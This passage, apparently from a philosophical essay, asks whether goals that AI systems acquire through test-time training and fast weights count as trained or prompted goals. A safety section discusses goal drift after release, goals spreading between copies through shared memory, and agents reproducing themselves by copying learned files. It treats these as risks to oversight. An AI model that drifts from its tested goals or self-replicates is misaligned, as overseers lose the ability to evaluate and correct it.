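Similar layers already run in widely available models, not just in research prototypes. One type is Kimi Delta Attention, which uses the delta rule with adjustable forgetting. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes it as correcting its state token by token, as DeltaNet does, while also letting obsolete information decay. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) treats DeltaNet and its variants as equivalent to a linear TTT layer.

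*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention in a model with 48 billion parameters. Its successors, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are far larger. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights of K3 in July 2026 and of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and both models use Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of their 93 layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 34 such layers out of 45 in GLM-5.3-Flash and 63 out of 72 in a Ling model with 560 billion parameters. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet, a closely related design, according to Qwen's model card. The gallery shows no delta-rule layers in GLM-5.4, Tencent's Hy4 or Mistral's trillion-parameter model.

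If gradient descent on fast weights counts as training, every prompt trains Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a user asks it for a cheap flight, the request causes an update in 69 layers at every token, and whatever those updates contribute to the model's search for low fares counts as trained. The same request to GLM-5.4 would count only as a prompt. Users would not notice the difference, and neither company would describe what happened as training.

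A defender of the view can try to exclude these layers because they forget, but ordinary training often shrinks weights a little at each step too, as Rannen-Triki and colleagues did in pretraining. A more promising restriction is to count only updates that reduce the error in predicting the next token, as pretraining does. This would include Tandon and colleagues' model and exclude the delta-rule layers, whose loss only measures how well values match keys. But it would also exclude Titans and the original TTT layers, and it is hard to justify. Fine-tuning on people's rankings of answers, the standard example of training a goal into a model, does not use the next-token loss either.

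### Whether the update has to be large

The other obvious restriction is size. Perhaps an update counts as training only if it changes a large enough share of the network. The state of a delta-rule layer is small. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, describes Kimi K3's state as one 128 by 128 matrix per attention head. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 96 heads per layer, so the 69 delta-rule layers hold about 109 million changing numbers in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-27B gives about 38 million. Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model changes 88 million of its parameters.

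Fine-tuning often changes few weights too. Developers commonly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and the length of their shorter side is called the rank. A rank-32 addition to a 5,120 by 17,408 matrix, the size used in Qwen3.8-27B's feed-forward blocks, has 32 × (5,120 + 17,408), or about 721,000, trainable numbers.

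| What changes | Changing numbers | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights in Tandon and colleagues' model | 88 million | 760 million | 11.6% |
| Rank-32 LoRA on one feed-forward matrix | 0.72 million | 89 million | 0.8% |
| Delta-rule state in Qwen3.8-27B | 38 million | 27 billion | 0.14% |
| Delta-rule state in Kimi K3 | 109 million | 2.8 trillion | 0.004% |

With a threshold of half a per cent, the reading assistant would count as trained and Kimi K3 would not count as trained by its prompts, as a defender wants. The threshold has to be that low because small adapters produce dispositions that everyone calls trained. The sycophantic models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* came from rank-32 LoRA. So did the misaligned models in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each trained in 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor. Raschka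 (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that one developer released BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, as a model for coding agents.

But the only reason to choose half a per cent as the cutoff is that it gives these verdicts. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrix would change 0.025 per cent of it, less than the share in Qwen3.8-27B, and that would still be fine-tuning. The share also depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and its changing state is 0.1 per cent of those, about 27 times the figure in the table. An engineer could also lower the share by adding parameters that the model never uses, which would not change its answers.

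The size of an update does affect how much the model can learn. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of 24 layers, their model failed to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer. It kept pace when they updated six, and updating twelve gave about the same result. The location of the update also matters. When Rannen-Triki and colleagues updated one block at a time, they got the best results from blocks in the middle of the network. These findings are about how much information an update can hold and how well the network can use it.

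The restriction to large updates also gives up the main idea of the same-operation argument. Under it, the same gradient steps on the same file would produce a trained goal in a small network and an untrained one in a large network. It would be more consistent to accept that prompts train Kimi K3.1 Pro, though usually very little.

### Goals without gradient descent

Learning without gradients raises a separate difficulty. The finished model of Ouyang and colleagues changes its fast weights by solving a regression problem. If the reading assistant worked that way, its thrift would be untrained on a strict version of the view, even though the file, the changed weights and the bookings might all be much the same. A defender will therefore want to count as training any procedure that changes weights to reduce a measured error on data. That covers regression, as well as evolutionary methods,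 which try random changes to the weights and keep those that score best.

The wider definition is needed in any case, because the same update can be described with or without a gradient step, and whether a goal is trained cannot depend on which description an engineer prefers. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) presents its delta-rule update without a gradient step, as the exact solution to the problem of staying close to the old, slightly decayed state while correcting the mismatch between what is stored and what should be. One can rewrite any gradient step, including those of pretraining, in a similar way, as the best compromise between following the slope of the loss downhill and staying near the old weights.

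Even the wider definition leaves it unclear whether a goal is trained when no learning rule produced the weights. Suppose an engineer copies the fast weights from Friday's session into a third assistant that has never read the file, and it books the cheap flight too. A defender can say that copying passes on a trained goal, as it does whenever a company installs a model on another server. But suppose somebody types in exactly the same numbers by chance. Under the same-operation argument, the difference between Monday and Friday didn't matter because the resulting weights were identical, and these weights are identical as well. If identical weights are enough to make the goal trained, the learning rule is as irrelevant as the date. Otherwise, the defender has to explain why the learning rule matters and the date does not.

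The most plausible answer is that the rule explains what the weights do. They favour cheap bids because a procedure repeatedly reduced its error on a file in which cheap bids won. The day of the week adds nothing to that explanation, and the numbers typed by chance have no such explanation. But the answer holds only if fast weights have their effect because the updates reduce the error. For key-value layers, Liu and colleagues found that networks performed about as well when trained with the inner step reversed, so that each update increased the error.

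## The view that the time of learning makes a goal trained

Whether a goal is trained may depend on when the system acquired it. On this view, a system's trained goals are the ones it already has when people start to use it, so the reading assistant's thrift is a prompted goal even though gradient descent wrote it into weights. The case for this view is reconstructed from what engineers write about learning and what lawyers and safety researchers write about released systems.

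### Why some engineers prefer "memorization"

Sun and colleagues call W a hidden state, not a parameter, and their sample code reflects this distinction. The code registers the matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q as trainable parameters so that the training program can adjust them. W is stored in a separate object, which the layer creates anew for each sequence and the training program never adjusts.

In *ATLAS*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a successor to Titans. They avoid the word "training" and prefer to call what the model does "test time memorization", for two reasons. The memory stores and retrieves information only within the current context, without changing the core parameters or the starting state from pretraining. Also, once the memory is cleared, typically no learning or skill carries over to a new context.

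ATLAS updates its memory with Muon, an optimiser that developers also use in ordinary training. Each update fits a whole window of recent tokens, while a TTT layer in its basic form fits only the latest one. The choice of word therefore does not reflect a weak learning rule. If the learning rule decided what counts as training, the word "training" would describe ATLAS better than the original TTT layer.

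Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), also leave the learning rule out of their classification. They sort systems that learn after release by where the learning is kept: in the context of one session, in an external store such as a file of notes, or in parameters that stay changed from session to session. By these definitions, the reading assistant counts as learning in context because its fast weights reset, even though it learns by gradient descent.

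### What developers can test and answer for

A second part of the case concerns responsibility. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that because developers normally freeze a model before release, evaluators test the same model that customers later use, and their report stays valid until the next version. The article contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions, so that after six months the report describes a system that no longer exists. In a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan likewise observes that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

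Defining "trained" by the time of learning gives the word a practical meaning, because the developer can fairly be held responsible for a goal that evaluators could have found before release, but not for one the model learned later from a customer's invoices.

However, the release date does not settle who is responsible for what a model learns. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer who successfully prevents a model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually changes it until it discriminates against clients. The agent caused the change but did not intend it, and probably knows far less about models than the developer does. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable. The European Union's AI Act also gives developers duties after release. Under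 its recital on post-market monitoring, providers of high-risk systems should keep monitoring them in use, partly because of the risks from systems that continue to learn. A developer may therefore be responsible for a tendency that nobody would say the developer trained.

### Before release, or in the outer loop

"Time of learning" can refer to the date of learning or to the training loop in which it happened. In the first sense, a goal is trained if the system acquired it before release. In the second, a goal is trained if the outer loop produced it, whatever the date. An ordinary language model has no inner loop of this kind, so all its training counts as outer-loop training. This fits Sun and colleagues' description of their outer loop as "at the same level" as regular training.

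The two readings usually agree, since developers normally run the outer loop before release and customers' files reach the inner loop afterwards. But in a network with TTT layers, the inner loop also runs before release, on every training sequence, because the outer loop adjusts the inner learning according to its results. Sun and colleagues trained on batches of about half a million tokens, or roughly 244 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For each sequence, each TTT layer started from the same W_0 and learned its own series of fast weights. The outer loop then changed the parameters slightly, and the program discarded the final fast weights from all 244 sequences.

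Suppose one of those sequences was a file of invoices for thrifty purchases, and by its last page the fast weights favoured cheap bids. On the calendar reading, this was a trained goal because it formed before release. But it was gone before the next batch, and no customer ever used a model that had it. If a customer later uploads the same invoices and the fast weights come to favour cheap bids again, that goal counts as prompted. A defender can add that a trained goal must survive until release. That handles the example, but the classification then depends on what the outer loop kept rather than on when the goal was learned.

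Fine-tuning after release causes the opposite problem. Suppose a company downloads a model that has been on the market for a year and fine-tunes it on thousands of purchasing decisions, which makes it thrifty. Thrift is then clearly a trained goal, but on the calendar reading it came too late to count as one. European regulators also treat such fine-tuning as continued development. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, which covers general-purpose models, a provider's obligations run from the start of pretraining through all later phases, including modifications to a model already on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A run below that threshold is still fine-tuning, because the threshold only determines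 who has legal duties.

The defender might reply that the fine-tuned model is a new product with its own release date, but then it is hard to say where one product ends and the next begins. Wilf-Townsend says that Cursor updates its Tab model, a coding assistant, several times a day. The reading assistant's fast weights change even more often, and a customer is using each new version. Later sessions start from Cursor's updates but not from the assistant's changes. That is the obvious reason to call Cursor's updates new versions and treat the assistant's as mere changes of state, but it belongs to the loops reading.

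| How the system became thrifty | Calendar reading | Loops reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before release | Trained | Trained |
| Fast weights, while reading a training sequence | Trained | Not trained |
| Fine-tuning after release | Not trained | Trained |
| Fast weights, while reading a customer's file | Not trained | Not trained |

The loops reading gives the expected answer in all four cases, but it is less clear when a system has more than two loops, or only one. Sun and colleagues suggest nesting further learning problems inside the small model. With three loops, the middle one would be inner to one neighbour and outer to the other. Dynamic evaluation has a single loop that keeps changing the same weights. When Rannen-Triki and colleagues reset the weights at the start of each book, the process worked like an inner loop. Without the reset, whatever the model learned from the first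 book became part of its starting point for the second. The gradient steps were of the same kind in both cases, and the difference was whether the model began later sequences with the updated weights.

### One set of numbers in two roles

A thought experiment isolates this difference. On Friday the reading assistant finishes the company's file, and its fast weights have reached a state W_t that makes it thrifty. An engineer saves W_t. On Monday the developer releases a second model that is the same in every other respect but has W_t as its starting state, W_0. (With Titans, the engineer would also have to save the momentum term, because the next update depends on it.)

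The numbers are identical, but in the first model they belonged to one session and a reset erased them, whereas in the second every customer's session begins with them and a reset restores them. Sun and colleagues mark the same distinction in their notation. All sequences share the initial state W_0, but later states differ between sequences. When the outer loop learns W_0, they also call it θ_init, because θ is their symbol for outer-loop parameters.

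The toy layer from earlier illustrates the change of role. Two exposures to the value 1 moved its weight from 0 to 0.75. If an engineer builds a new layer that starts at 0.75 and the next token has the value −1, the weight falls to −0.125 in both layers, because the update depends only on the current weight and the new token. At the end of the session, the old layer resets to 0 and the new one to 0.75.

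Companies may one day do something similar on purpose. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche imagines firms paying to maintain custom weights that keep learning from their code, internal documents and public Slack messages. He argues that at a large enough scale, keeping weight updates makes more sense than recomputing them in each session.

Someone who thinks the learning rule decides whether a goal is trained would say that the thrift was a trained goal on Friday and that the engineer merely copied it. If the time of learning decides, the answer differs between the two models, even though their thrift came from the same episode of learning. The first model acquired the thrift after its own release, so on Friday it was a prompted goal. The second model had it before release, so from Monday it is a trained one.

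The loops reading allows several answers. If "trained" describes a goal's history, the thrift never became a trained goal, because the inner loop wrote W_t and saving a file is not training. This answer is consistent but odd, because every customer now gets a thrifty assistant and evaluators can test for the thrift before release. No prompt mentions the thrift, so it is hard to see how it could be a prompted goal either.

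If "trained" describes a role, the thrift became a trained goal when W_t replaced W_0 as the initial weights. But a definition based only on role would also count some prompts as trained goals. A developer could start every session with the sentence "keep spending low", which would affect every customer and return after every reset, but would still be a prompt.

A defender can exclude that sentence by requiring that a learning procedure wrote the state and that later sessions start from it. The thrift then becomes trained when the engineer installs W_t as the new starting state. By the same test, the persistent memory in Titans is correctly classed as trained, even though it sits in front of every input as a prompt would. But timing alone then no longer determines whether a goal is trained, because the requirement of a learning procedure comes from the view that the learning rule matters.

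A stricter defender might also require results from many sequences, since the outer loop uses those. Suppose an engineer stores states from a hundred files, tests each on a thousand purchasing requests, and releases the one that saves the most money. This is a crude outer loop, similar to evolutionary methods, and thrift becomes a trained goal when the engineer picks that state. An engineer who releases a single untested state has not run such a loop. This answer fits best with the idea that the outer loop matters, but it means that two companies could sell identical models and only one would have a trained goal.

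### A trained readiness to take up goals

Defenders of the loops reading still have to explain what the outer loop contributed to the reading assistant's thrift, since the file would have had no useful effect without it. Their best answer is that the outer loop trained a readiness to take up goals from input, and the file determined which goal. Sun and colleagues describe the outer loop as selecting the inner loop's task from a family of possible tasks, and note that this task determines what kind of features W will learn. Knoche writes that Titans learn "a learning procedure" for what to store and what to forget. Neither discusses goals, but extending their descriptions to goals is natural. It also makes the reading assistant resemble the prompted one, which learned to follow instructions through fine-tuning and got the goal of saving money from the company's sentence.

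Researchers could check this claim by giving the same model a second file in which the most expensive bid always wins. If the model then books business class, the files are supplying the goals. If it economises after reading any set of invoices, even lavish ones, the thrift came from the outer loop and the file only triggered it, so it should count as trained under the loops reading. The result could also fall in between, for example if the model became thrifty after ten invoices but extravagant only after a thousand.

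Developers could run such tests before release, because the readiness exists before any customer uploads a file. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose similar tests on a larger scale, in which evaluators would put a learning system through long series of controlled sessions and pause its learning at intervals to measure how its behaviour had changed. They warn that the results might not carry over to real use, because tiny differences in input could grow into large differences in behaviour, and a system might settle into stable patterns that never appeared in the test sessions.

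In a legal parallel, Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Recital 128 exempts changes that come from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The assessment therefore covers a range of possible learning, not each thing the system later learns. The rule concerns compliance and would apply equally to learning in stored notes or in permanent weights, so it does not help decide which goals are trained.

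The main difficulty is that every trained goal depends on an earlier readiness to learn. A few thousand purchasing decisions could make the fine-tuned assistant thrifty because pretraining had left it ready to learn from them. If a goal is always credited to an earlier stage of training, the fine-tuned assistant's thrift is not a trained goal either. The readiness is real, but it does not separate the two cases, so the defender has to add that fine-tuning changed the starting point of later sessions while the customer's file did not.

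The comparison with people is also awkward for this view. Sun and colleagues think human learning resembles their inner loop more than ordinary training, because a person learns from one long stream of experience, without separate training and testing periods. If evolution is the outer loop, a taste for thrift that someone acquires during a hard winter is like a goal from a prompt, even if it lasts for life. A defender can accept this and treat "trained" as an engineering term that has no bearing on what a person really wants. But then the defender cannot use the loops reading to show that the reading assistant's thrift is any less its own.

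### Updates that people can read and reverse

Release matters in practice because it is the last point at which developers control everything a model learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work, because developers apply their safeguards last and no later learning can undo them. Learning during use removes this advantage and lets goals change after release. A system may adapt to whatever its job rewards, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. It may reflect on its conflicting values and replace them with a simpler one. Goals may also spread between copies of a system that share a memory.

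The essay describes these risks as much more severe when a system can drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested and when people cannot read what it has learned. Notes in plain language make both problems easier to manage. A monitor can look for worrying entries, a filter can check what the system retained instead of everything it saw, and people can delete memories if the system's behaviour drifts too far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly notes that someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

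Fast weights fall between these two cases. They are easy to reverse, because a reset erases everything the reading assistant learned from the file. But nobody can identify the thrift by inspecting the weights, or remove it while keeping the suppliers' names the assistant learned from the same invoices. Saving the state, as Knoche proposes, makes reversal harder too. The company could restore an earlier copy, but it would have to know when the unwanted goal appeared, and it would lose everything useful the system had learned since. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend mechanisms that pause learning or roll it back when monitors can no longer predict where it is heading. They also list human-readable memory among the defences that should accompany such tests.

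None of this supports the calendar reading. An assistant can write a note and update its weights on the same day, yet the safety argument applies very differently to the two. The loops reading does somewhat better, because a reset removes only what the inner loop learned, but it has nothing to do with whether people can read what was learned.

Text may not be enough for everything a system has to learn. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which introduces the series that the June essay belongs to, finds a strong case that some effective continual learning needs weight updates, because language models struggle with many interrelated details in their context. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights, although the June essay treats opaque shared memories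 as the greater worry.

Freezing a system completely also has risks. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that fixed systems are not a viable safer alternative, because the world changes around them and they eventually either fail unsafely or need people to step in. An assistant that keeps readable notes avoids part of this problem, since it can record a new price list or safety rule without changing its weights.

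## The view that only feedback on success makes a goal trained

The reading assistant became thrifty by reading about other people's purchases, before any of its own bookings had saved or wasted money. On a third view, its thrift is therefore not a trained goal. Learning gives a system a goal only when the learning responds to how well the system's actions achieved some outcome, regardless of the learning rule or when the learning happens. This view draws on philosophical theories of desire and agency that are older than TTT layers, so applying it to fast weights is a reconstruction.

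### How learning gives a state its job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asks how a person's reasons can explain an action that nerve signals already explain. He answers by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens on warm days because its owner has connected a thermostat to the motor. The rising temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led the owner to connect the thermostat to the door rather than the furnace, perhaps the discovery that an open door cools the house.

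Dretske holds that reasons explain behaviour in the second way, and that learning makes the connections. In his standard case, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already correlates with the light but at first has no effect on the rat's paws. After enough rewarded presses, that state comes to cause pressing because it correlates with the light. Dretske says that learning has "recruited" the state. It now has the function of indicating the light, and he counts it as a simple belief.

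On this theory, the desire is what drives the recruiting. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) summarises a basic desire for food as the animal's tendency to form such links when a movement produces food.

Timothy Schroeder developed this idea into a full theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He argues that of desire's three faces, action, pleasure and reward, only reward is essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. "Reward" is a technical term for whatever triggers this kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells an example from later work by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds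 with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to repeat the step, and on this theory the smile, or the approval behind it, is something he wants. The signal is the difference between the reward he received and the reward his brain had predicted.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder blurs two meanings of "reward" in *Three Faces of Desire*. In ordinary use, a reward is something a person earns, and it changes later behaviour because the person expects more of the same. In experimental psychology, it is anything that reinforces behaviour, with or without awareness. A theory of reinforcement reveals the nature of desire only if the two meanings coincide.

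Schroeder's theory also fits the budget assistants less well than it seems to. On his account, a desire drives learning rather than resulting from it. When developers fine-tune a model with rewards, their scoring procedure drives the learning, and they switch that procedure off before release. Taken strictly, the theory implies that the finished assistant, whose weights no longer change, has no desire to save money.

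### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, avoids this result by making a system's learning history decisive. He starts from Dretske's conditions for agency and finds them too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" because an internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. That satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from changes in the score.

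AlexNet was given the correct label for each picture, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. DQN received only a number, which didn't indicate the best move, and each move changed the next screen. To do well, it had to learn which moves led to high-scoring positions, including moves that earned no immediate reward.

DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts that estimate in the direction of this error:

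R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on future reward.

Suppose a purchasing assistant learns by this rule. Asking for a second quote earns no reward, but it lets the assistant choose a cheaper bid, which earns a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. On the first purchase, the estimate for choosing the cheaper bid rises to 5 and the estimate for asking stays at 0. On the second, asking leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for asking rises to 2.25. The assistant has begun to ask for quotes because asking leads to a choice that earns a reward.

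Butlin makes this sensitivity to "instrumental value" the mark of an agent. By his definition, an agent has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively. That learning uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to increase a particular kind of feedback over a series of interactions. He intends this account to cover having goals too. A system keeps its goals when engineers freeze it, because its learning history still explains its outputs. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further. He thinks systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

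The 2022 paper offers its account as one sense of "goal" among several, and it sets aside what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. This account is more demanding than the working definition of a goal, which does not require any history of learning.

### Why fast weights would hold something closer to belief

Key-value binding resembles AlexNet's training in both respects. Each token supplies the correct value for its key, and the small model's answer does not affect which token of the file comes next. The same is true of the reading assistant's next-token updates.

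Psychologists draw a similar contrast between two kinds of animal learning. The rat at the lever learned by operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. Pavlov's dogs learned by classical conditioning, in which meat powder followed the bell whatever the dogs did. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account of representation covers both kinds. A system that reads a file is like the dogs, because the next invoice arrives whatever the system predicted.

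DQN also learns from an error, but the two errors are very different. Suppose one invoice shows that the company paid twice the going rate for a printer. A system that learns to predict the file treats that purchase as the correct answer, so the update makes similar purchases more probable, while a system that learns from money saved treats it as a failure and becomes less likely to make similar purchases. The reading assistant became thrifty because thrift was common in the file, not because thrift saved money.

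Training the assistant on its own output does not change this. Its words then do affect its later inputs, but the update makes those words more probable whether the booking was good or bad. If a customer writes "well done" after a cheap booking, the update raises the probability of both the booking and the praise. It would do the same for an expensive booking and the complaint that followed. On this view, however, systems that use reward during inference could acquire goals while in use.

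The fast weights therefore hold something closer to a memory or a belief about the company than to a goal. They may still have a function, as Butlin uses the word, because the updates preserve whatever helps the layer return the right values. But something can have a function without pursuing any goal, like the heart.

A belief can change behaviour by changing how an agent pursues a goal it already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "realizer" desires, which are desires for an instance of something the person already wants. For example, someone who wants to be civil may want not to yell at a drunk under the window tonight. If fine-tuning gave the reading assistant the goal of serving its customers, the assistant may have learned from the file only that this customer likes low prices. The cheap flight to Madrid would then come from an older trained goal and a new belief.

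### What this implies for the budget assistants

This view explains the prompted assistant similarly. The assistant may have an older goal of following instructions, and the company's sentence specifies what following them involves today. Its thrift is not trained, because it was never rewarded for thrifty actions.

The fine-tuned assistant is harder to classify because the answer depends on how developers used their thousands of purchasing decisions. If they trained the model to reproduce a careful buyer's decisions, it learned as AlexNet did. On this view, its thrift is then not a trained goal, even though it is stored in permanent weights, which engineers would find a strange use of "trained".

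If the developers instead let the model choose and rewarded its thrifty choices, the assistant would be closer to DQN but might still not meet Butlin's definition. Butlin excludes systems that solve multi-armed bandit problems, in which a learner tries several options with unknown payoffs and its choice never changes the situation it faces next. An assistant that receives a separate score for each isolated purchase is in much the same position. A defender can answer that even one booking consists of many tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, so a score for the whole booking rewards early tokens for what they led to. That seems enough to meet the definition. But such a score would not teach the assistant to ask for a quote now to save money later unless the scored episodes included both steps.

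### Goals that come from imitation

Many people will object that prediction and imitation can also produce goals. Suppose the assistant that learned by copying a careful buyer passes the test that separates a goal from a habit, for example by repairing a printer that would cost more to replace. It would then have a goal that it learned without any reward.

Butlin discusses such mimics and denies that they are agents. The training data look as they do because the careful buyer chose each purchase for what it would save. But the mimic got no feedback on savings in training, since the correct output was simply the one on record. Butlin writes that talk of instrumental value in the mimic's case is an "interpretative gloss" on the function it learned. He also denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents. Their outputs do not affect their inputs during that training, so they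 cannot learn to exploit such effects. A model might predict the next word partly by computing which words could follow it, but this would not make the model an agent if the computation served only to predict that next word.

This answer is convincing for a mimic that repeats recorded choices, but weaker for one that handles cases no record covers. If nobody in the data ever repaired a printer, the lower price of repair seems to be part of the best explanation of why the mimic chose it. On Butlin's account, one could reply that the mimic is still approximating what the buyer would have done. A defender could also concede that the mimic has a goal in the weaker, working sense and deny only that the goal is trained. But no prompt mentioned thrift either, so the mimic would have a goal that was neither trained nor prompted.

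The objection applies to fewer systems than it otherwise would because developers commonly add reinforcement learning after pretraining, as in Butlin's example of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. But the added reward does not explain every disposition of the finished model. If pretraining produced a goal-like tendency that the later rewards neither strengthened nor weakened, this view has no good category for it.

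### When the reward and the goal differ

Even when reward shapes a system, the system may end up pursuing something else. Suppose two assistants are trained on a booking site that always lists the cheapest offer first. One learns to compare prices, and the other learns to take the first offer. Both receive the same rewards, so training favours neither. After release, they use a site that lists sponsored offers first. The second assistant overspends on every trip because it learned to prefer the top of the list, even though its developers rewarded low spending.

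What people pursue can also differ from what rewards them. Pober imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs but tries them to please a host and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, a desire depends on what the reward system treats as a reward when it arrives, which suggests that Marge wanted frog legs before she tasted them. Pober instead ties desire to what the system expects to be rewarding, because expectation is what motivates. In addiction, the expected reward keeps exceeding the reward the drug delivers, so a person may keep pursuing a drug that no longer satisfies them.

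A defender can reply that the view makes feedback on success necessary for a trained goal without specifying which goal will result. This is consistent, but something else must then determine what the goal is. If the history of reward determines it, the second assistant has the goal of low spending and pursues it badly, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. If present behaviour determines it, the assistant has only a habit of taking first offers. Anyone who needed to predict its next booking would choose the description based on present behaviour. But then the history of reward explains only how the assistant came to be that way, not what it is after.

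### Swampman

A view that makes goals depend on a history of learning must also account for agents that have no such history. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, Swampman, reaches for a glass of water and seems to want a drink. He has never learned anything, so if desires require a history of learning, he does not want one. Ludwig makes a similar point with a man who is convinced that he has existed for exactly five minutes, but who would still comfortably explain his behaviour by his reasons.

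Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. He argues that accounts based only on what happens at the moment of action have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a problem for accounts that look for reasoning, but less of one for the working definition, since DQN can work towards a high score from many different positions and AlexNet does nothing comparable.

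Schroeder argues in *Monsters Among Us* that the demand for a history is untenable, although learning is central to his own theory of desire. He imagines a child born with the hearing regions of her brain already arranged like an adult's. Learning would never have to select that arrangement, so a theory based on learning history would imply that she cannot represent sounds, even though she responds to them like everyone else. The fast weights that someone typed in by chance raise the same problem for software.

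Schroeder proposes that control, instead of history, can determine what something represents. When someone moves a saltshaker and a peppershaker to show how two cyclists collided, the shakers represent the cyclists for as long as that person controls them, whatever their manufacturer intended. In *New norms for teleosemantics* (2004), Schroeder looks for a natural equivalent of this control in "cybernetic governance", or regulation by feedback.

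This gives the defender a version of the view that avoids the Swampman problem. While the reading assistant reads, the inner loop keeps correcting its fast weights to match the text, which again makes them a record of the file. No comparable process corrects them towards lower spending, but none corrects the fine-tuned assistant's frozen weights either. If the fine-tuned assistant has a goal because it compares prices and changes its choice when it finds a better one, the reading assistant can do that too, and the view no longer distinguishes the two.

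### Theories of desire that ignore history

Under most theories of desire, whether a state counts as a desire does not depend on how it arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theories are action-based, like Stalnaker's, and treat a desire as a disposition to act on one's beliefs. On this view, if the assistants have beliefs, all three want to save money for as long as the disposition lasts. Some versions do make origin matter, because they define desires as states with the biological function of producing action.

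The usual objection to action-based theories is that they count too many things as desires. Pober cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Similarly, an assistant with a bare tendency to choose cheap flights might not want cheap flights, and a history of reward for choosing them would not obviously change that.

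Pleasure-based theories of desire are stricter. *Pleasure and Desire* describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. On this view, none of the assistants wants anything unless it can feel pleasure, and calling a training score a reward does not make it supply pleasure.

Theories based on goodness cause the most trouble for the feedback view, because they weaken its contrast between belief and desire. On the simplest such theory, wanting something is believing that it is good. If the file leads the reading assistant to believe that low spending is good, and not just that the company prefers it, then the assistant wants to spend less, even though it learned this only by predicting text. David Lewis argued that equating desires with beliefs about goodness produces inconsistencies in decision theory, because rational agents revise the two differently.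 Other philosophers have defended reformulated versions of the theory.

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light. By that standard, an assistant that kept returning to considerations in favour of a lower price might have such a desire, whether a reward, a file or a sentence in the prompt had started it. Someone who accepts any of these theories can still call the fine-tuned assistant's thrift "trained", but the word would then describe where the thrift came from, not whether the assistant wants to save money. Functionalist and interpretationist theories, which require enough of these features together, make it easier to treat the distinction as a matter of degree.

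## The view that trained and prompted goals differ only in degree

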